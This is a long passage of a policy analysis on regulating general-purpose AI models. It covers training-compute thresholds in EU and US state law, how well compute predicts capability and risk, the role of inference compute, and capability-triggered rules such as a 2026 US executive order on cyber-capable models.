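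This is a good reason for requiring documentation, but it does not by itself explain why only general-purpose models should need it. A company might sell the transcription model from the Commission's example to hundreds of hospitals, where one wrongly transcribed dose could harm a patient. The hospitals would know as little about its training as they would about a chatbot's. But they could test it on a few hundred recordings and count its mistakes. Buyers of a general-purpose model have no such simple test, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they depend more on what the developer tells them.

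The open-source exemption weakens the case because it removes the duty to write documentation for these customers. The Commission considers published weights and information about use transparent enough. That may be true for the software company, whose engineers can test the weights themselves, but the hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can.

Timing is another difficulty. The information is partly meant to help companies comply with the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the July 2026 amendments postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until December 2027, the recruiter can ask the developer for documentation but does not have to meet the requirements that the documentation is meant to help with.

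Documentation also helps only if the deployer wants to prevent the harm. The hospital would want to know that a model performs badly on abbreviated notes, and could change how its nurses write them. The companion chatbot's maker may earn more the longer teenagers keep talking, so it might not change the product even after reading about the model's limitations.

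## Training compute thresholds and how they work

Legislators in the EU and three US states chose training compute as a proxy for identifying the most capable general-purpose models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the first full defence of that choice, but conceded that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

### The case for counting operations

The main practical advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before a training run begins. A law can therefore require a developer to secure its data centre before there are any weights to steal.

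A compute threshold also spares small firms and university groups, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and a 10^26 run at about $70 million. These figures assume what they call an optimistic price for renting chips, and they leave out staff and earlier experiments. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 of them about a year.

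A developer that cuts training compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model, whereas it could adjust a model to do badly on one benchmark without making it less useful. Small cuts weaken a model less than large ones. A company planning to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could trim that to just under 10^25, and its customers would hardly notice.

Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can confirm this to a regulator without seeing the training data or the model's design. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no cloud company to confirm its usage.

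Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. Developers of models above the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would largely determine which precautions they had to take. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. If the threshold is only a filter, catching a harmless model is a tolerable error, because its developer only has to do some testing and paperwork. Heim and Koessler would not use compute to regulate discrimination in hiring, which depends on how an employer uses a model, or copyright infringement, which can involve small models as well as large ones.

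### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

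For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, multiplying 6 by both numbers gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, but below the 10^25 at which the stricter rules begin. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens comes to about 3.8 × 10^25, which is well above the EU's higher threshold but well below California's. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, gives the same figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3.

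| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose test (10^23) | EU systemic risk (10^25) | US state laws (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |

A developer can also calculate how many tokens it would take for a model to reach a threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens, and the 405-billion-parameter model would cross 10^26 FLOP at about 41 trillion.

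### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts.

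*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission decides. If the developer fails, it has to meet the Act's stricter duties, which cover the security of the model's weights and physical infrastructure.

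The rebuttal partly makes up for the threshold's age. As the leading models improve, a company that trains a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP should find it easier each year to show that the model is far behind them. But each company has to make its own argument, and the AI Office, which has 145 people, has to read them all.

A recital of the EU AI Act counts all the computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. They point out that research linking compute to performance measures pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to it. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, except for one small robotics model. They also worry that companies adapting someone else's model would have to redo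 the calculation for every version.

Their point about size holds only while post-training remains small. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and as much again for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and the model would cross California's threshold only if the reinforcement learning counted. The Commission has dealt with their worry about adapted models differently. According to The Stack, its guidelines hold a company that modifies a model responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

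### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. On its own, this definition would make a start-up's lightly adapted copy of a very large model a new frontier model. The law avoids burdening the start-up by defining frontier developers as only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute. Because intent counts, the law also covers a company when it starts a large run, before it reaches the threshold.

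All frontier developers in California must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Unlike the EU, California does not let a developer avoid obligations by showing that its model is weak. Its law also gives officials no power to designate a dangerous model for regulation if it was trained with less than 10^26 operations.

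The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law by setting a minimum training cost of $100 million and covering distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the law applies only to large developers, and only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

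Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two, with some additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports that the law uses the same 10^26 threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

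Removing distilled models from the New York law made it simpler but left a gap. A company could train a small model on the outputs of a very large one and keep much of the large model's ability to find software flaws. The large model would be a frontier model under the law, but the small one probably would not, because its own training took little compute. The EU could still designate the small model as one with systemic risk.

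### How many models cross the thresholds

President Biden's executive order introduced a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first model known to cross it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation argues that the definitions that now use this threshold have no strong technical basis.

Epoch AI's latest list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. It put only two of the 33, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26 FLOP. It has since identified Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

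Forecasters expected the number of models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its more cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, gave 61 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148, and 165 above 10^25.

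It is hard to tell whether growth has kept to these forecasts, because companies rarely publish their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that it is among the things they disclose least. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that researchers have no estimate for almost any leading model of the past year, and that existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Even a much smaller error can matter. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be on either side of California's threshold. Anthropic can calculate the figure precisely, but a journalist or a rival cannot check it.

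### The dispute over a federal bill

In October 2026 the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP became an issue in Washington. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, posted on X that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces part of the post, says the draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models.

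Twelve developers had crossed that threshold by mid-2025, far fewer than most of Silicon Valley. The claim is stronger about what will happen "eventually." Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continued, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $1 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. How much this would hurt them depends on the bill's duties and on any exemption for small companies. A separate bipartisan draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, sets its threshold at 10^26, which would delay the same problem for some years.

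### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to understand and plan for, but its meaning changes as technology improves. Heim and Koessler note that better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also give three reasons to raise it: cheaper chips bring smaller companies within its scope, experience may show that models just above it are harmless, and society may get better at resisting attacks.

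Legislators could instead index the threshold, so that a formula adjusts it automatically. They would first have to decide what to keep constant. A threshold meant to spare companies with small budgets should rise as chips get cheaper, while one meant to cover models with a given level of skill should fall as training methods improve. The $100 million minimum in New York's original bill was a simple index of the first kind, since the same sum buys more computation each year. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar minimum, which developers would have calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to a state Assembly analysis.

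A relative threshold compares each model with its contemporaries. Epoch AI, for example, labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses performance instead of compute and defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

The choice of method makes a large difference within two years. The table below applies each method to three models, using Epoch AI's estimates. Both indexed thresholds start at 10^26 in October 2023, the month of Biden's order. One follows the price of computation, and the other follows the training compute of leading language models, which has grown about fivefold a year.

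| Threshold | Level in October 2025 (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) | Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Indexed to the price of computation | 1.9 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Indexed to leading models' compute | 2.5 × 10^27 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One-tenth of the largest known run | 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

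The index that follows leading models would have covered no known model, because it started above every existing model and rose as fast as they grew. A relative threshold always covers at least the largest model. It also keeps the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch AI's main projection, about 11 notable models a year would have at least a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030.

A relative threshold is hard for developers to apply because it depends on their rivals' compute figures, which are mostly secret. A regulator could collect those figures in confidence and publish the threshold once a year, though a very large training run could still raise it sharply. A more serious objection is that a model doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. Suppose the leading models of 2026 can attack hospital networks. A company that reached the same level in 2029 might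 be exempt because the leading models by then used much more compute, but hospitals would be safe only if their defences had also improved.

### Who can change a threshold

In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the figure by April 2026, but that it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in October. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. Predictability matters to a company partway through a long training run.

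California's legislators kept more control for themselves. An early version of SB 1047 would have let a new state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) later warned that provisions for updating would probably be dropped from California's AI bills unless someone championed them. This partly happened with SB 53. A California Assembly analysis lists the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions among the provisions that legislators removed to address opponents' concerns.

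California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Under SB 53, the department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour a fixed number over a relative one, even if the number has to change occasionally.

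## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

A compute threshold works only if models trained with more compute are more capable and more capable models are more dangerous. A model's danger depends partly on who uses it and for what, so data about training cannot show how dangerous it is. The relationship between compute and capability is easier to test. It is strong among models that one developer builds with the same methods and data, but much weaker across companies and years.

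### Compute and test scores

Language models predict text more accurately as developers increase compute, data and model size. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they are regular enough for a developer to estimate how much a bigger training run will help before paying for it.

Regulators care less about text prediction than about what a model can do, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. To relate capability to compute, they used a simple equation:

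capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate is rough because each family had only four models, and k was 0.20 in one family and 0.12 in another.

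Models with the same overall score can differ on particular tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, but the lowest was 0.46. The correlations are high partly because the index is built from the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than their overall score predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A model's overall score could therefore mislead a regulator worried about hacking, even if compute predicted that score perfectly.

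Training compute predicts performance much less accurately when the comparison includes models from many developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. With ten times the compute, a typical model's score would rise from 50% to about 69%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance across all the models, and 45% among those from major developers.

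Models still differed in performance after accounting for compute, developer and release date. Among the major developers' models, those at the 10th percentile for efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match those at the 90th. This gap is much wider than the tenfold difference between the EU's compute threshold and California's. A company could train one model with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and another with 10^26 FLOP and find that they performed equally well.

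Mertens and colleagues found a much stronger link among the best models of each period, where they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This figure relies on an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI is right and the rest of the calculation stays the same, compute accounts for about 60% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 instead of all of it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most uncertain estimates, compute was still the main reason the best models had improved, so the general finding looks sounder than the percentage.

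All such studies leave out important models. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) omits many top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because there are no compute estimates for them. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute those models use while reasoning.

### Algorithmic progress

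Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of skill. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a skill that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP two years later.

Most newer estimates show a faster fall in the training compute needed for a given skill. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed for a skill that first required 10^26 FLOP.

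| Estimate | Reduction per year | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| Older Epoch AI estimate | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

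On the best guess, training a model as capable as one just above California's threshold would, two years later, take a tenth of the compute in the EU's threshold. At the high end, it would take less than the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

The range is wide because researchers can estimate compute for only a few models, and their trend lines depend heavily on which ones they include. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that had reached each level of skill with the least compute so far, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A comment on that post objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do. That is a good objection to the figure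 as a measure of scientific progress, but it matters less to a regulator. If the first model with a dangerous skill uses compute inefficiently, a threshold based on its compute will soon miss more efficient models with the same skill.

Small developers may benefit less than large ones from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get larger. For example, the transformer's advantage over an older architecture grew from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues, the largest savings go to companies that already train very large models, and thresholds become outdated more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to a scale 100,000 times larger.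 Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

### Better data and distillation

Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay for specialised material and use other models to generate examples. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that was trained with about the same amount of compute but scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge.

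Small models can also match larger predecessors with much less compute. In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro after about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. These are low scores, so the comparison shows how quickly the compute needed for modest skills falls. The compute needed for the most advanced skills may not fall as quickly.

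Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is one way to reduce the training compute a model needs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a distilled version of a 10^26 FLOP model would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below every threshold for the most capable models. But DistilBERT is an old and simple model, and its ratio may not apply to a model that can run a long cyberattack.

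Small models' successes were central to the best-known early criticism of compute thresholds. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker pointed out that Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had over 20 times as many parameters. Parameter counts can exaggerate differences in training compute, though, because developers often train small models on more text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 120 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.

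Two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Hooker also warned that the thresholds ignored the compute a model uses after training. That warning has held up better than the rest of the criticism. Hooker proposed replacing the thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to each year's models and an index that combines several measures of performance.

### Post-training and tools

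Post-training can improve a model greatly with little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Post-training usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so a developer could use 10^23 FLOP to improve a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and get the performance of one trained with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

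Including post-training in the total, as the EU and California do, doesn't solve this problem. The developer's total rises by only 1%, because the law counts operations in post-training and pre-training equally. Post-training would make much difference to whether a model crosses a threshold only once developers used a lot of compute for it.

The estimates of 5 to 20 times predate reasoning models, and companies have published too little about their post-training to support a reliable newer figure. Indirect evidence suggests the effect is large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

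Models trained with more compute do not always score higher. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, slightly below o1-mini, a small reasoning model released months earlier. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3 and less than GPT-5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers, uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

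Tools can increase a model's abilities without changing its weights or its training compute. A model that can only suggest code becomes more capable when the software company in the earlier example lets it run that code, read the error messages and try again.

### Inference compute

A deployer can also get better answers by letting a model generate more reasoning before it answers. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. A 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, while 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 200 times as much, or 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases.

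Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, with about 5 as a middle value. By that rule, 200 times the inference compute is worth about 40 times the pre-training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model would then perform like one trained with 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the state thresholds, although its actual training compute is below the EU threshold. With the lowest value in Ord's range, it would perform like a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, still well above the EU threshold.

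The rule applies only to some tasks. Extra reasoning helps most when a problem has many steps or an answer that the model can check, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking probably belongs in this group, since an attempt to break into a server either works or fails, but ranking job applicants probably doesn't. Many methods also reach a point where more inference stops helping, though developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

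The cost of inference limits the danger for a while. A company that uses 100 times as much inference on each task can do only 1% as many tasks with the same chips, so a skill that depends on long reasoning will spread more slowly than one that is already in the weights. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a result that costs 200 times as much as an ordinary answer would fall to the ordinary answer's current price in about two to three and a half years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

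### Proposals to govern inference

None of the existing compute thresholds accounts for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found this omission in the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. The laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the paper does not compare, also count only training compute.

As one fix, Ord suggests that a law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, whose developer has trained it to make good use of long reasoning. Coverage would still depend on what the developer does, and ordinary small models would be exempt. However, officials would have to decide what counts as training for long reasoning, and Ord accepts that the rule would be less clear than a single number. Reasoning models are also now common, so most covered models might qualify only through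 the lower threshold.

If the threshold also counted a deployer's inference compute, the same model could be exempt when it answers a short question and covered when someone gives it a hard one. The developer could not know in advance which rules applied, and Ord notes that the law would then regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself.

Ansari proposes regulating inference directly, and assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. For example, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of inference, as banks do with account holders. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty as relying on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. These ratings show only whether the technology exists, and Ansari judges that none of the methods would be adequate against a deployer with the resources of a capable state.

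Monitoring inference also intrudes on more people than monitoring training does. A handful of companies carry out very large training runs, but hundreds of millions of people send questions to chatbots, some about their health or marriages. Measuring how much a customer uses a model reveals much less than reading what they send, and would be enough to identify the heaviest users. Neither method works for models that people run on their own computers.

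### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these problems. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how thresholds serve as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that if a rule depended on tested capabilities, someone could steal a dangerous model before the rule applied.

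A compute filter can rank some models wrongly and still work, provided that the regulator examines all the dangerous ones. It therefore doesn't matter that Grok 4 used more compute than better models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued, when GPT-4 was still a leading model, that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The scores of GPT-4.5 and o1-mini show that this is no longer a safe assumption, so the case for a filter now depends on how many errors are acceptable.

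Missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than examining a safe one. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and five are dangerous. A low compute threshold covers 40 models, including all five, while a high one covers ten, including four. Under the low threshold, 35 of the 40 examined models, or 88%, turn out to be safe. If each examination costs €1 million, the low threshold costs €30 million more and catches one more dangerous model. That is worth paying if the model could shut down a hospital network. Under the high threshold, nobody examines that model, so later testing can't correct the mistake.

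The acceptable rate of false alarms falls as the duties get heavier. If the law delayed the release of every covered model, and each delay cost €50 million, the low threshold would cost an extra €1.5 billion. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly defends thresholds for duties such as registration but asks for careful cost-benefit analysis before a law restricts how companies deploy a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. To reduce the burden of false alarms, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting technically skilled officials grant quick exemptions.

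A filter for registration and basic testing could therefore be acceptable even if nine in ten of the models it flags aren't dangerous, but it should miss very few that are. Current thresholds may well keep false alarms within that limit, since even the EU's threshold covered only a few dozen known models in mid-2025. Regulators don't know how many dangerous models current thresholds miss, because they have no systematic results for models below the thresholds.

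Regulators could test a random sample of models below the threshold to find out how common a dangerous skill is among them. If they tested 60 and found none with the skill, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 models below the threshold had it. Thousands of small models could still include many dangerous ones, so the sample should favour models that do unusually well for their compute. The Commission could use the results to designate individual models under the AI Act, but California would have to change its law to do the same.

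A compute filter also has to keep up as skills spread to other models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best model with freely available weights was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. A regulator that discovers a dangerous hacking skill in a large closed model may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill. Lowering the threshold helps only while dangerous training runs still need large data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

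## Rules triggered by measured capability

A rule can apply to models based on a measured capability. For example, a regulator worried about hacking can have models attack a practice network and apply the rule to every model that gets past a set point. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so measuring capability directly removes one of the two proxies. Such a rule would cover a small model that had learned to break into computers from a larger model's outputs, but not a large model that was bad at it. The regulator can still use compute to decide which models to test.

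Researchers call such a test a capability evaluation. Testers choose tasks that resemble the danger, give the model the tools it would need, let it try many times and compare its success rate with the threshold. The choice of tasks, tools and number of attempts affects the result.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The United States adopted such a trigger after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic cited a large increase in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing.

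Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. An attacker has to do both, but they are different skills, and a benchmark for finding flaws might have missed much of what was new about Mythos. Whether a model crosses a threshold for "cyber capability" therefore depends heavily on which tasks the test includes.

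Anthropic's lead did not last long. In late June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol and said it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*, 2026).

The White House intervened before it had a formal process for doing so. It asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials also drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 90 days before wider release. President Trump called off the signing, Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

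### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
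3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks, decides after consulting other officials.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

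The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in this procedure authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created a licence this way without a new or existing statute, and the order does not invoke one.

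Designation does not mean that a model should stay off the market. The order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital identify which flaws to repair first.

The trigger measures only cyber capability. A model that could help a novice produce a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's standard. President Biden's definition, by contrast, included biological weapons and the evasion of human control. A cyber benchmark also can't show whether the recruiter's system ranks applicants unfairly, even if that system runs on a covered model.

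### Export controls and delayed releases

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had launched Fable for general use that same week, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The controls barred foreigners from using either model, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the release of GPT-5.6. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

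Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied having approved the public release and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

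*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, disputes that account, arguing that the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

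The official was right about the order, which requires no permission. But a company thinking of refusing a request had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market. These events all happened before the government finished the voluntary framework, so they are better evidence of the pressure on developers than of how the framework works.

### An unpublished framework

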